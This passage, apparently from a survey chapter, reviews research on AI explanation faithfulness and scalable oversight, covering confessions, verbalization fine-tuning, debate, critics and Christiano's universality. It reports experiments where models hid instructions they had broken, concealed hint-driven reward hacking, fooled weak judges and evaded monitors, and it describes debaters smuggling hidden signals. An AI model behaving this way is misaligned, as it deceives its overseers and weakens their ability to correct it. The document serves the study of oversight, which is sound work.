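| The same, with added admissions | 32.5% | 11.7% |

Preference training made explanations less faithful in three of the four cases and more faithful in the fourth, BiasQA with the smaller reward model. The direction of the effect therefore depends on what the particular reward model scores highly.

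The remedy worked much better against stereotypes than against copied solutions. In the Math Book setting, explanations were still less faithful than before the training. A simpler version adds the sentence whenever the answer changes at all, so the developer doesn't need to know the right answer. But a model's answers also vary by chance, so this version is less accurate. When Ferreira and colleagues used the larger reward model to select the best of several responses, the simpler version removed 9% of the gap due to the solutions and 32% due to the professions, compared with 41% and 71% for the other version.

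This method checks the explanation with an experiment, so the reward model doesn't have to guess whether the text is true. But the experiment covers only influences that somebody has thought of and knows how to remove. A developer who can find the forbidden solution in every prompt could usually just delete it. The method would be more valuable if training on known influences also made a model more honest about unknown ones, but two controlled settings are not enough to establish that it does.

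### Confessions

OpenAI tried to avoid the conflict between a good score and an honest explanation by rewarding them separately, as Christiano had considered. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the company's experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking, then one of its leading models. After the model answers a user, it is asked for a report called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

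A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score has no effect on the reward for the answer. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence, which made the letter look correct although the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model said that it had not met the requirement.

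The copied painting keeps its score of 0.9 even if A names the source. A loses nothing by confessing, but confessing doesn't discourage copying either. This differs from a scheme where B reads the explanation before scoring the picture. OpenAI presents confessions as a tool for finding bad behavior, not preventing it. For example, a developer could use them to find a flaw in the main reward and fix it before training again.

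On tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the average probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. The denominator includes responses in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. For example, the model would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations if it broke an instruction in half of its responses, and 44% if it broke one in a tenth of them.

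A reward model scores the confession for honesty, usually without information about what actually happened. OpenAI notes that developers often lack this information too, and that they could penalize the violation directly if they had it. The worry is that the model being trained will learn to write confessions that only look honest.

OpenAI tested this by using a weaker model, which the larger one could fool, to judge both the answers and the confessions. During training, the weak judge's scores for the answers rose while a stronger judge's scores fell. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed nearly every time it had broken an instruction. OpenAI's explanation is that it is generally easier to tell the truth and point to the evidence than to invent a coherent story that gets past the judge.

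This is encouraging because it suggests that an honesty reward can work even with a poor judge, but it depends on the truth being easier to tell than a lie. For the hospital model that uses only a patient's postcode, "I based my recommendation on the symptoms" is no harder to write than the real reason, and a judge who checks the file will find those symptoms there. The model may also be unable to identify the real reason, and rewarding honesty can't make it report a reason it can't identify. OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, for example over ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't detected.

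The method worked even when the model answered without a chain of thought, so it could remain useful if models write less reasoning. But OpenAI described the experiment as a small proof of concept, and a confession mainly covers whether the model broke its instructions, not how it reached its answer.

### Teaching a model to mention what influenced it

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to get models to admit in their chain of thought to reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that the developer didn't intend. Before a model has a chance to learn any reward hacks, their method, verbalization fine-tuning, trains it to mention hints that influence its answers.

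Researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. When the hint changed the answer but the chain of thought didn't mention it, they took the reasoning from the version without the hint and had Claude 4 Sonnet edit it to switch to the hinted answer and give the hint as the reason. They then trained Llama to imitate the resulting texts, using only two kinds of hint. Because Llama almost never admitted following a hint on its own, Claude wrote nearly all the admissions in the training data.

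The researchers then trained the model using reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward. On 90% of the questions, a hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the model was rewarded for choosing it. The other questions had no hint, and the model was rewarded for choosing the right answer. In both cases, the reward depended only on the final answer.

The researchers wanted to know how often the model followed a hint without admitting it:

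undetected rate = (share of answers the hint influenced) × (1 − share of those that admit it)

They compared their method with no preparation at all, and with consistency training, which teaches a model to ignore hints. These are the averages for the five kinds of hint that the preparation did not cover:

| Preparation | Admissions before reinforcement learning | Admissions afterwards | Undetected rate afterwards |
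|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Consistency training | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% |

All three models learned to follow the hints almost every time, so the difference comes from how often they admitted it. Consistency training had looked better before reinforcement learning, with an undetected rate of 2.5%, compared with 6% for verbalization fine-tuning. But the consistency-trained model soon learned to follow hints again under the flawed reward, and it had also learned not to mention them.

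The rate at which the model admitted using hints rose from 43% to 94% during reinforcement learning, even though nobody rewarded admissions. Turpin and colleagues had predicted that a model already inclined to discuss hints would find it easier to exploit them openly than to conceal them. The result is promising because nobody has to judge the model's honesty while it is learning to cheat. The researchers do the checking earlier, when they test whether a hint changed an answer and Claude writes the admission to match.

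The high rate of admissions doesn't show that the model could tell when a hint had influenced it. By the end of training, hints determined virtually every answer to questions that contained them, so admitting their influence every time was almost always correct. To test this ability, the researchers looked at earlier stages of training and averaged how often the model admitted a real influence and how often it avoided claiming one that wasn't there. The average, which would be 50% by chance, peaked at 77% and then fell to 57% as the model began to admit an influence almost every time.

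The admissions also became less useful. Before reinforcement learning, many included both the hinted answer and the one the reasoning supported. Afterwards, the model mostly just noted that it had a hint. It sometimes used similar language on questions without any hint, which could trigger false alarms.

In a further test, the researchers left three kinds of hint out of the reinforcement learning. The model still learned to follow them more often, and the undetected rate was 15%, compared with 63% without preparation. So the habit of admitting hints carried over to some extent, but all the hints were fairly similar, and the habit might not carry over to reward hacks that are unusual or hard to describe. Training a model to discuss hacks might even lead it to discover some it would otherwise have missed, if they are so complicated that it can carry them out only by reasoning about them.

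### Rewarding explanations that match measured causes

Other researchers have proposed using the results of such experiments directly as a reward. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes changing one factor in a prompt at a time. One label records whether the change flips the model's decision, and another records whether the explanation mentions the factor. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model when the two labels match, which should teach it to mention the factors that affected its decision and leave out those that didn't.

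Suppose both hospital models give an explanation that cites only the patient's symptoms. Model A, which uses the symptoms, earns this reward for both factors, because I and M are both "yes" for the symptoms and both "no" for the postcode. Model B, which uses the postcode instead, earns it for neither, because I and M disagree on both. Model B could earn the reward by citing only the postcode, even though the hospital would dislike that explanation much more.

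This comes closer to rewarding faithfulness than any judge's opinion of the text could. But the labels, like the scores from deleting cited words, don't reflect what an explanation claims about a factor. The reward might also change the decision instead of the explanation. If the same training updates both, a model could learn to ignore a relevant symptom, leaving one fewer factor to report.

The paper also proposes a more basic form of training, in which the model learns to answer yes or no when asked whether a certain change would flip its decision. It includes a plan to test whether training on one kind of change, such as random insertions, carries over to another, such as adding the user's opinion. If it doesn't, the training would produce honest reports only about influences that researchers already know how to measure, and overseers need the least help with those.

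*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) and *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) also train models to reason more faithfully, so researchers now try to improve faithfulness during training as well as measure it afterward.

### Leaving the reasoning ungraded

Rewarding reasoning text for looking good can make it less informative, so a developer might prefer not to reward it at all. OpenAI recommends this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of initial guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage published on September 28, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because otherwise the model may learn to evade chain-of-thought monitoring.

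A developer can follow this guideline and still have monitors read the reasoning, as long as it doesn't use the monitors' verdicts as rewards. Turpin and colleagues similarly suggest using admissions to find flaws in the reward or to discard bad answers once the model is in use, but not training the model against the monitor that detects the admissions.

Some evidence supports leaving reasoning ungraded. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites work by Chua and Evans on models that learned from reward models which scored the whole chain of thought. These models favored unfaithful responses over faithful ones with every kind of hint tested. Models rewarded only for their final answers did better at mentioning hints, although the survey notes that this is a narrow measure of faithfulness.

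Hiding a model's reasoning from graders removes an incentive to mislead them, but it adds no incentive to inform them, so the reasoning can still be unfaithful. In the experiment by Turpin and colleagues, the reward never depended on the reasoning, yet the model without preparation concealed the influence of hints in 88% of its responses. It could follow a simple hint without writing about it, and nothing in the training encouraged it to mention the hint.

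Leaving the reasoning ungraded has other drawbacks. The developer can't use rewards to correct bad steps that lead to right answers, or to make the text clearer or more complete. Training on answers also still changes the reasoning, since the same network produces both. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what their chains of thought look like.

Developers who follow the guideline therefore need to keep checking whether the ungraded text is still informative. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. These checks can show when the reasoning is becoming less useful. But if the company repeatedly adjusted its training until the scores improved, it would be selecting for reasoning that does well on those tests, which is a weaker form of the pressure it wanted to avoid.

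Outside researchers can examine the incentives too. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether the reasoning behind any such attempt would be detectable. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information, including evidence behind their conclusions, but it cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

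## Checking a justification instead of trusting an explanation

An overseer who cannot be sure that a system's explanations are honest can ask for arguments they can check without trusting the system. Suppose a system claims that 8,633 is not prime because 89 × 97 = 8,633. Anyone can check the multiplication without knowing whether the system searched for the factors, remembered them or guessed.

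A verifiable justification is an argument for an output that the overseer can check. Unlike a faithful explanation, it doesn't have to describe how the system reached the output, just as a valid proof establishes a theorem no matter how someone found the proof.

### When a checkable argument is enough

Suppose a company asks an AI system to choose between two job applicants. The system recommends Anna and says that she has ten years of experience, has managed a large team and speaks German. The company can confirm all of this, and it may be a good case for hiring her. But the system might have written an equally good case for the other applicant, Peter, if it had preferred him. The confirmed facts show that Anna is qualified, but they don't show whether bias affected the choice. To find that out, the company would have to learn the system's actual reasons or run an experiment, such as swapping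 the names on the applications.

A checkable argument can be enough when the question is about the output itself, such as whether a theorem is true or a program sorts a list correctly. The system's actual reasons matter when the standard applies to how it reached the output, as with discrimination or plagiarism, or when people will rely on the system in cases that nobody checks. For example, if a hospital model bases its diagnoses on patients' postcodes, a blood test can confirm a diagnosis but can't show that the model would recognize the same illness in a patient from another postcode.

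A sound justification may also cover too little. A proof that a program calculates the right total doesn't rule out that it also leaks the customer database, unless the proof covers everything the program does.

Shah and colleagues replace full informed oversight with a more modest target, amplified oversight. This target suits checking justifications because it requires only the feedback that a fully informed person would give on a single output. If two systems produce the same flawless proof by different methods, a fully informed person would approve both, so the overseer can give the right feedback without knowing the methods. This approval covers only the proof, so the next output needs its own check.

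### Do explanations help people judge answers?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps somebody make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. In their main example, an AI says that a maze has a way out, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person must trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds. Similarly, for many hard problems in computer science, finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking one is quick.

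A verifiable explanation can make even an inaccurate AI useful. In another of their examples, an AI that labels images is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people tell with certainty when it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone can accept those answers and work out the rest, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. This is called complementary performance: the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

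Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier studies of people working with an AI, and classified each by whether the AI's explanation enabled verification. In all five cases where it did, the team outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, the team failed to do this, and in the remaining three it also succeeded with just the AI's answer and a confidence score. The pattern is clear, but five is a small number, and Fok and Weld were classifying studies whose results were already known.

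Most of the unsuccessful explanations described which features had influenced the model. If an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its enthusiastic opening, the highlighted words look like a good reason, but the review may end by calling the film terrible. Even if the highlight accurately showed what influenced the AI, the reader could not use it to verify the answer. By contrast, if the question is where Albert Einstein was born, the reader can verify the answer from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia.

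Verification can also work in only one direction. A path that runs through a wall shows that the AI's argument is bad, but the maze may still have a way out. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to one exit doesn't show that the other two are farther away.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* why many earlier studies had overstated how much explanations helped. In those studies, the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it raised their scores. In one study of deceptive hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

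Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged beer and book reviews and answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly canceled out. Explanations written by experts did not solve this over-reliance. The participants were crowd workers doing tasks that needed little training, so the results may not apply to specialists such as doctors.

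*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a more recent experiment at Google DeepMind, separated the parts of an explanation. People judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Over all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of several raters was right 71.3%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the assistant's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

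The researchers then showed raters different parts of the assistant's work on the difficult sentences. Showing only the search results and quotations worked best. This raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's hidden verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right, but when it was wrong, raters did significantly worse than they did without help. With majority votes from raters who saw only the evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

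These results fit Fok and Weld's theory, because a rater can compare a quotation with the sentence, whereas a verdict gives them nothing to check. In a later round, however, the raters were more practiced and scored 82.7% over the whole set without help. The evidence no longer improved their judgments of the difficult sentences, and the assistant's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made those judgments worse.

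### Critiques

An overseer can check a justification offered for an output or a critique offered against it. Shah and colleagues use the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even an expert would need a very long time to verify all of it, but if a second AI system points to a flaw in a few lines, a lawyer can quickly judge whether the flaw is real.

The same paper describes two early successes. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained a model to write critiques that helped people find problems in summaries. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained critic models to find bugs in code written by AI, and raters who used them caught more bugs than unaided raters. However, Jain and colleagues note that the raters and the critic together did not outperform the critic alone.

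Critics can also invent problems, so the overseer has to check what they write. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates when weaker AI judges benefit from a critic. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed with the answer. The judge saw the whole problem and decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the stronger model defended its answer and there was no critic.

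The critic helped in three of the five model pairs tested, adding 7 to 16 points to a score that weights correct and incorrect answers equally. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, and they rejected right answers about as often as before. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges tended to summarize the critic's objection instead of testing it. Letting the two sides reply to each other after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

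Elasky and colleagues suggest testing, before using a critic, whether it spots wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge checks its claims. Five pairs are too few to establish this as a general rule, and all the tasks had answers that a program could check.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) narrows the judge's task further, for work too difficult for anyone to evaluate as a whole. The judge decides only whether one specific, falsifiable claim in a critique is correct, which makes it harder for a polished style to influence the verdict. The method doesn't help when the critic finds no flaw, because the work may be sound or may have a flaw the critic can't detect.

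### Training a system to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a system to make its solutions easier to check. In a prover-verifier game, one model, the prover, learns to write solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, can evaluate. For example, a prover that skips steps in a calculation might learn to write them out. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports that Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that this training also made solutions easier for people with limited time to check. According to Elasky and colleagues, however, the method optimizes for readable reasoning, not for true conclusions. The written solution may also differ from the way the prover found the answer. This is harmless for a theorem, but in a hiring decision it could make a bad reason harder to discover.

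Once a system writes checkable steps, the overseer has to decide how many to check. Zhang and colleagues ask when a person can safely accept a claim from a language model without seeing inside the model. In their procedure, the person checks details one at a time, rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it after enough have passed. They want to guarantee that the chance of accepting a false claim stays below a chosen limit whatever the model does, and that the chance of accepting a true claim stays above another. Answers that only clarify the argument don't count as evidence.

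The guarantees require each check to have a known chance of exposing a false claim. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule with J requirements has no conflicts. If the claim is false, an organizer who checks one requirement at random has at least a 1/J chance of finding a conflict. With 50 requirements and a single conflict, the chance that k random checks all miss it is (49/50)^k. Bringing this below 5% takes 149 checks, about three times as much work as going through the list once.

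Random checks work much better when an error affects many of the possible checks. Suppose the model outputs C as the product of two large tables of numbers, A and B. The reviewer can choose a random column of zeros and ones, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results differ with probability at least one half, so five independent checks miss the error at most about 3% of the time. For tables with 100 rows and 100 columns, computing the product the ordinary way takes a million multiplications, while each check takes at most 30,000.

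Each added check also gives the reviewer another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If the reviewer raises a false alarm in 1% of checks, a correct product passes five checks 95% of the time, but a correct schedule passes 149 checks only 22% of the time. Zhang and colleagues show that several small checks can meet both targets when one large check is too demanding, provided that splitting the work makes each check easy enough.

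These guarantees depend on the structure of the task. For example, nobody knows how likely a random question is to expose a bad hiring recommendation. Zhang and colleagues also tested a related procedure on difficult exam questions, with a second language model as the reviewer. Answers that the reviewer accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how reliably a person would carry out the checks.

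### Debate

An overseer may be unable to tell whether a critique is right. "AI safety via debate" (Irving et al., 2018) proposes letting the system that produced the answer respond to it. Two copies of an AI system argue before a judge, and training rewards the copy that convinces the judge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program, which its author defends against a critic. The critic claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The critic objects to a step that relies on outside software, and the author cites that software's documentation. The critic replies that the company uses a different version. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without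 understanding the rest of the program.

If every claim rests on ten smaller ones, an argument six levels deep has a million claims at the bottom, but the debate follows a single path down to one of them. The author has to be ready to defend every path, because the critic could choose any of them. Shah and colleagues note that, with ideal debaters, a judge limited to fairly quick computations could in theory decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time.

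Debate is also an attempt to get the knowledge that informed oversight requires. The opponent is a copy of the system, so it may have the same information, and it gains by revealing evidence against the answer. A copy of Christiano's plagiarist, for instance, might be able to identify the original painting, and doing so would help it win. This works only if refuting a lie is easier than getting away with one. Debate also gives neither side an incentive to reveal a reason that wouldn't help it win.

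### Missing information and missing skill

Experiments with debate have produced conflicting results, partly because judges can be at a disadvantage in different ways. In one common setup, the judge has to answer a question about a long story that only the debaters can read. The judge sees only their arguments and short quotations that software has confirmed are genuine. According to Elasky and colleagues, a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues found that debate helped in this setting. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, included tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker model. Shah and colleagues report that on these tasks, debate did not significantly outperform asking the judge for the answer directly.

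When a judge lacks the text, a genuine quotation supplies a missing fact that any competent reader can use. If the judge has the facts but lacks skill, debate supplies more arguments, and evaluating them may take the skill the judge lacks. The advantage of debate also shrinks when the judge can read the story, which suggests that some of the benefit came from finding evidence, not from reasoning better about it.

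Neither setup closely matches a person overseeing a much more capable system. Shah and colleagues point out that hiding a text leaves the judge's reasoning intact, while a weak AI judge may reason so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise. A future system could exceed its overseers in knowledge, reasoning and persuasiveness at once.

How much debate appears to help also depends on what it is compared with. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. In many studies, they assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, which makes judges less accurate and debate look better. Elasky and colleagues instead let the stronger model defend its own answer, and still found a benefit when the critic was better than the judge and the judge checked the critic's claims.

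Newer studies with human judges are moderately encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technological developments and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading the arguments:

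| Judge and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so debate moved individual people from below chance to slightly above it. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant, but most of the AI judges tested showed no gain comparable to people's. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit for people carried over to related questions, although that gain was not statistically significant either. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 that nobody had trained to win debates, so the experiment doesn't show how people would fare against systems rewarded for persuading them.

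### Training with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The judge was a weaker Gemini model. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted the answer. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which received one minus the reward for the solution.

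Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when a program rewarded the model by checking its answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Keeping accuracy near its peak matters more than this small gain in peak accuracy, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

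The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored longer text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also restrict a critic that needs more space to explain a real error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

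The judge in this experiment assessed only whether the final answer was correct, as an outcome reward model does. It never saw the private reasoning that each side wrote before its public text.

### When nobody can find the false step

Debate can also fail when both sides argue skillfully and the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose Alice defends a false claim with a 200-step argument in which every step has to be true. One step is false, but neither Alice nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. Bob may still know that the conclusion is wrong. For instance, quick tests can show that a large number isn't prime without revealing its factors.

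The judge has time to check one step. If Bob chooses it at random, he has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the false one, so he loses 99.5% of the time even though he knows the claim is false. If the judge sided with Bob whenever he insisted that there was an error somewhere, Bob could also defeat any sound 200-step argument.

Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it arose naturally in earlier experiments. Cross-examination, an earlier addition to debate, lets a debater question a copy of its opponent that has no memory of the current debate, and hold the opponent to the copy's answer. This catches an opponent who changes its story to suit the argument, but it does not solve the problem because Alice never has to contradict herself.

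One reply is to make Alice write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge any part of it. For a computer program, this would mean documenting why every piece of the code works. An honest debater can then win efficiently, but the debate loses its main advantage of letting the two sides go straight to the disputed point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, in which Bob estimates the probability that each step is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to pick a step and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. If Bob gives each of the 200 steps a probability of 0.995, his estimates imply that about one is false, so the argument doesn't establish the conclusion. Alice can't show that any particular estimate is wrong because she doesn't know where the error is either. Bob wins if neither of them can find a fault in his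 estimates.

This protection can also hurt honest debaters. Suppose all 200 steps are true, but Bob gives each one a probability of 0.995. Each number is off by only half a percentage point, yet if the steps are independent, Bob should give the whole argument a 0.995^200, or about 37%, chance of being sound. Alice therefore needs a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. A large set of tests that together make it likely that a program works, even if Bob doubts that any one test is sufficient, would suit her better than a long series of steps that must all be true.

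Alice may be unable to find a stable argument for some true claims, and the procedure then rejects them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a safe failure. They prove that an honest Bob, using about as much computation as a dishonest Alice, can win against her on average even when her argument is unstable. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in an earlier version's main theorem, caused by how that version defined stability.

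The proof assumes that humans correctly answer the small questions at the end of a debate, and it describes how debaters behave once each has settled on a nearly optimal strategy. Real training may not reach that point, and real judges have biases. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues, which finds that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win and that a diverse jury might reduce this risk. Carro and colleagues' own experiments also suggest that diversity matters. When similar judges deliberated together, those in the minority who had the right answer abandoned it more often than those who had the wrong answer corrected it. Diverse groups showed the opposite pattern.

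### A true verdict that misleads

Even if the judge reaches the right verdict, a debater can influence what else the judge comes to believe. Suppose the question is whether a lease allows a tenant to leave early. Ten passages show that it does, and a debater needs only three of them to win, so it could choose the three that make the landlord look dishonest. The judge would reach the correct verdict from true statements, but would also form an opinion about the landlord's honesty, which nobody had debated.

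Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe this as a debater with two objectives. Φ measures how well it does at the task, such as its chance of winning, and Ψ measures some other effect of the debate. The debater chooses its strategy to maximize the average of

Φ + λΨ

while keeping the average of Φ above an acceptable level. The number λ sets how much the other effect counts. If many strategies win about equally often, the debater can choose among them according to Ψ at almost no cost.

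For example, they analyze a debate in which one side reports a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any that are inaccurate. The judge has to allow small errors, so the debater can shift every report slightly up or down to signal a hidden fact unrelated to the question. When the shifts are small, the information in each report grows with the square of the shift, so a debater who halves the shift needs four times as many reports to reveal the same amount. A long debate can therefore reveal a good deal without changing the verdict.

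Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also look for shifts that persist over many reports. This makes the signal harder to send, but it gives the judge more work and guards only against this strategy. Their results are mathematical and measure how much information the debate contains, not whether a person would notice it or be misled by it.

A judge in the lease debate who checked every statement would have no reason to object to any of them. But informed oversight would also require the judge to know why the debater chose those three passages, because that is an intrinsic reason behind its output.

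## Knowledge the system does not or cannot put into words

The debater that picked three passages to make the landlord look dishonest could state that reason in one sentence. Other intrinsic reasons have never taken the form of a sentence, and it is hard to say what an overseer would have to learn to know them.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide which card payments to block and to write a short note on each decision. From millions of past payments, the model may have learned a pattern that combines thousands of slight differences in time, place and amount, and that nobody could describe in much less space than the network itself takes up. It may also block more payments by customers with foreign surnames. One sentence could describe this bias, but the model may be unable to write it if nothing in training connected the bias to the notes. Finally, the model may work out that two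 accounts belong to the same person, approve a payment for that reason, and leave the reason out of the note.

If the bank asked the model, it might well mention the shared owner. It probably wouldn't mention the bias, and no answer short enough to read could convey the pattern.

### Ascribing beliefs to a computation

Paul Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* tries to define what it would take for an overseer to know everything a system knows, even if the system states none of it. Christiano says he has no idea how to define knowledge, so he works with beliefs. The overseer, perhaps a team of people with AI assistants, answers questions in ordinary language, and its answers count as its beliefs. The system being overseen might be dishonest, and this method would then miss much of what it believes, so he allows many ways of ascribing beliefs to that system.

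One way to ascribe beliefs to a computation is to assume that it is trying to achieve something and ask which beliefs would make its behavior sensible. From a chess program's moves, an observer might conclude that it "believes" a pawn is worth three moves' head start. Another way is to ask how the output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number were not prime, then in some sense it knows that the number is prime. An observer can also ascribe beliefs to one part of a computation, or two sets of beliefs to a system that answers differently in English and Spanish. Christiano doesn't claim that any of these methods is the correct one. The overseer has to know at least as much as the system would know under any reasonable method of ascribing beliefs.

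A method of ascribing beliefs to a system is reasonable if it doesn't do the hard work itself. For example, a program that prints "yes" whatever the input will give the right answer when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but anyone who ascribes a belief in the theorem to this program has supplied all the mathematics. Christiano has no precise rule for deciding which methods are reasonable, and he calls this the biggest source of informality in his definition.

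### Which beliefs are better informed?

Learning something true can make a person less accurate on some questions. A forecaster who sees dark clouds may raise her estimate of the chance of rain from 30% to 80%, and then it stays dry. So one set of beliefs can be better informed than another without being more accurate on every question.

Christiano instead asks whose beliefs an observer would trust. Let E stand for the observer's expectations, E_O for the overseer's, and E_C for those ascribed to the computation. The overseer's beliefs epistemically dominate the computation's if

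E[ X | Φ(E_O, E_C) ] = E[ E_O[X] | Φ(E_O, E_C) ]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. Let X be 1 if a payment is fraudulent and 0 if it isn't, and suppose the observer learns that the overseer puts the chance of fraud at 90% and the bank's model puts it at 20%. If the overseer's beliefs dominate, the observer should settle on 90%. If the observer would go any lower, the model's 20% must reflect something that the observer thinks the overseer has missed.

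An overseer is *ascription universal* if its stated beliefs dominate every set of beliefs that a reasonable method would ascribe to the computation it oversees. No single overseer could do this for all possible computations, so Christiano lets the overseer grow with the system. It should need only slightly more computing power than the system, and it may use the system as a hint, for example by inspecting a network's internal values throughout training.

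Dominance depends on the observer. Somebody who has just thought of a secret number knows something the overseer doesn't, so they can't regard the overseer as universal under this definition. Christiano agreed with a commenter that relaxing this requirement would be better. This dependence on the observer also limits what a developer can conclude. For example, Google's engineers might have good reason to believe that their system serves its users well, while a user with different beliefs disagrees.

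### Why a universal overseer would be enough

With a universal overseer, the informed oversight problem has a short solution. It rests on three assumptions:

1. The overseer rewards each action *a* with r(a) = E_O[U(a)], its honest expectation of the action's true value.
2. The agent always takes the action with the highest reward.
3. The overseer is universal, so an observer who hears what the overseer and the agent each believe will adopt the overseer's expectations.

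Suppose the agent chooses a₁ over a₂. The second assumption implies that a₁ earns at least as much reward as a₂. The overseer therefore expects a₁ to be at least as valuable, by the first assumption, and so does the observer, by the third. The observer should then believe that the agent chose correctly. In Christiano's art example, a universal overseer would know that the agent had copied the painting, because the agent knows it, and would give the copy a low score.

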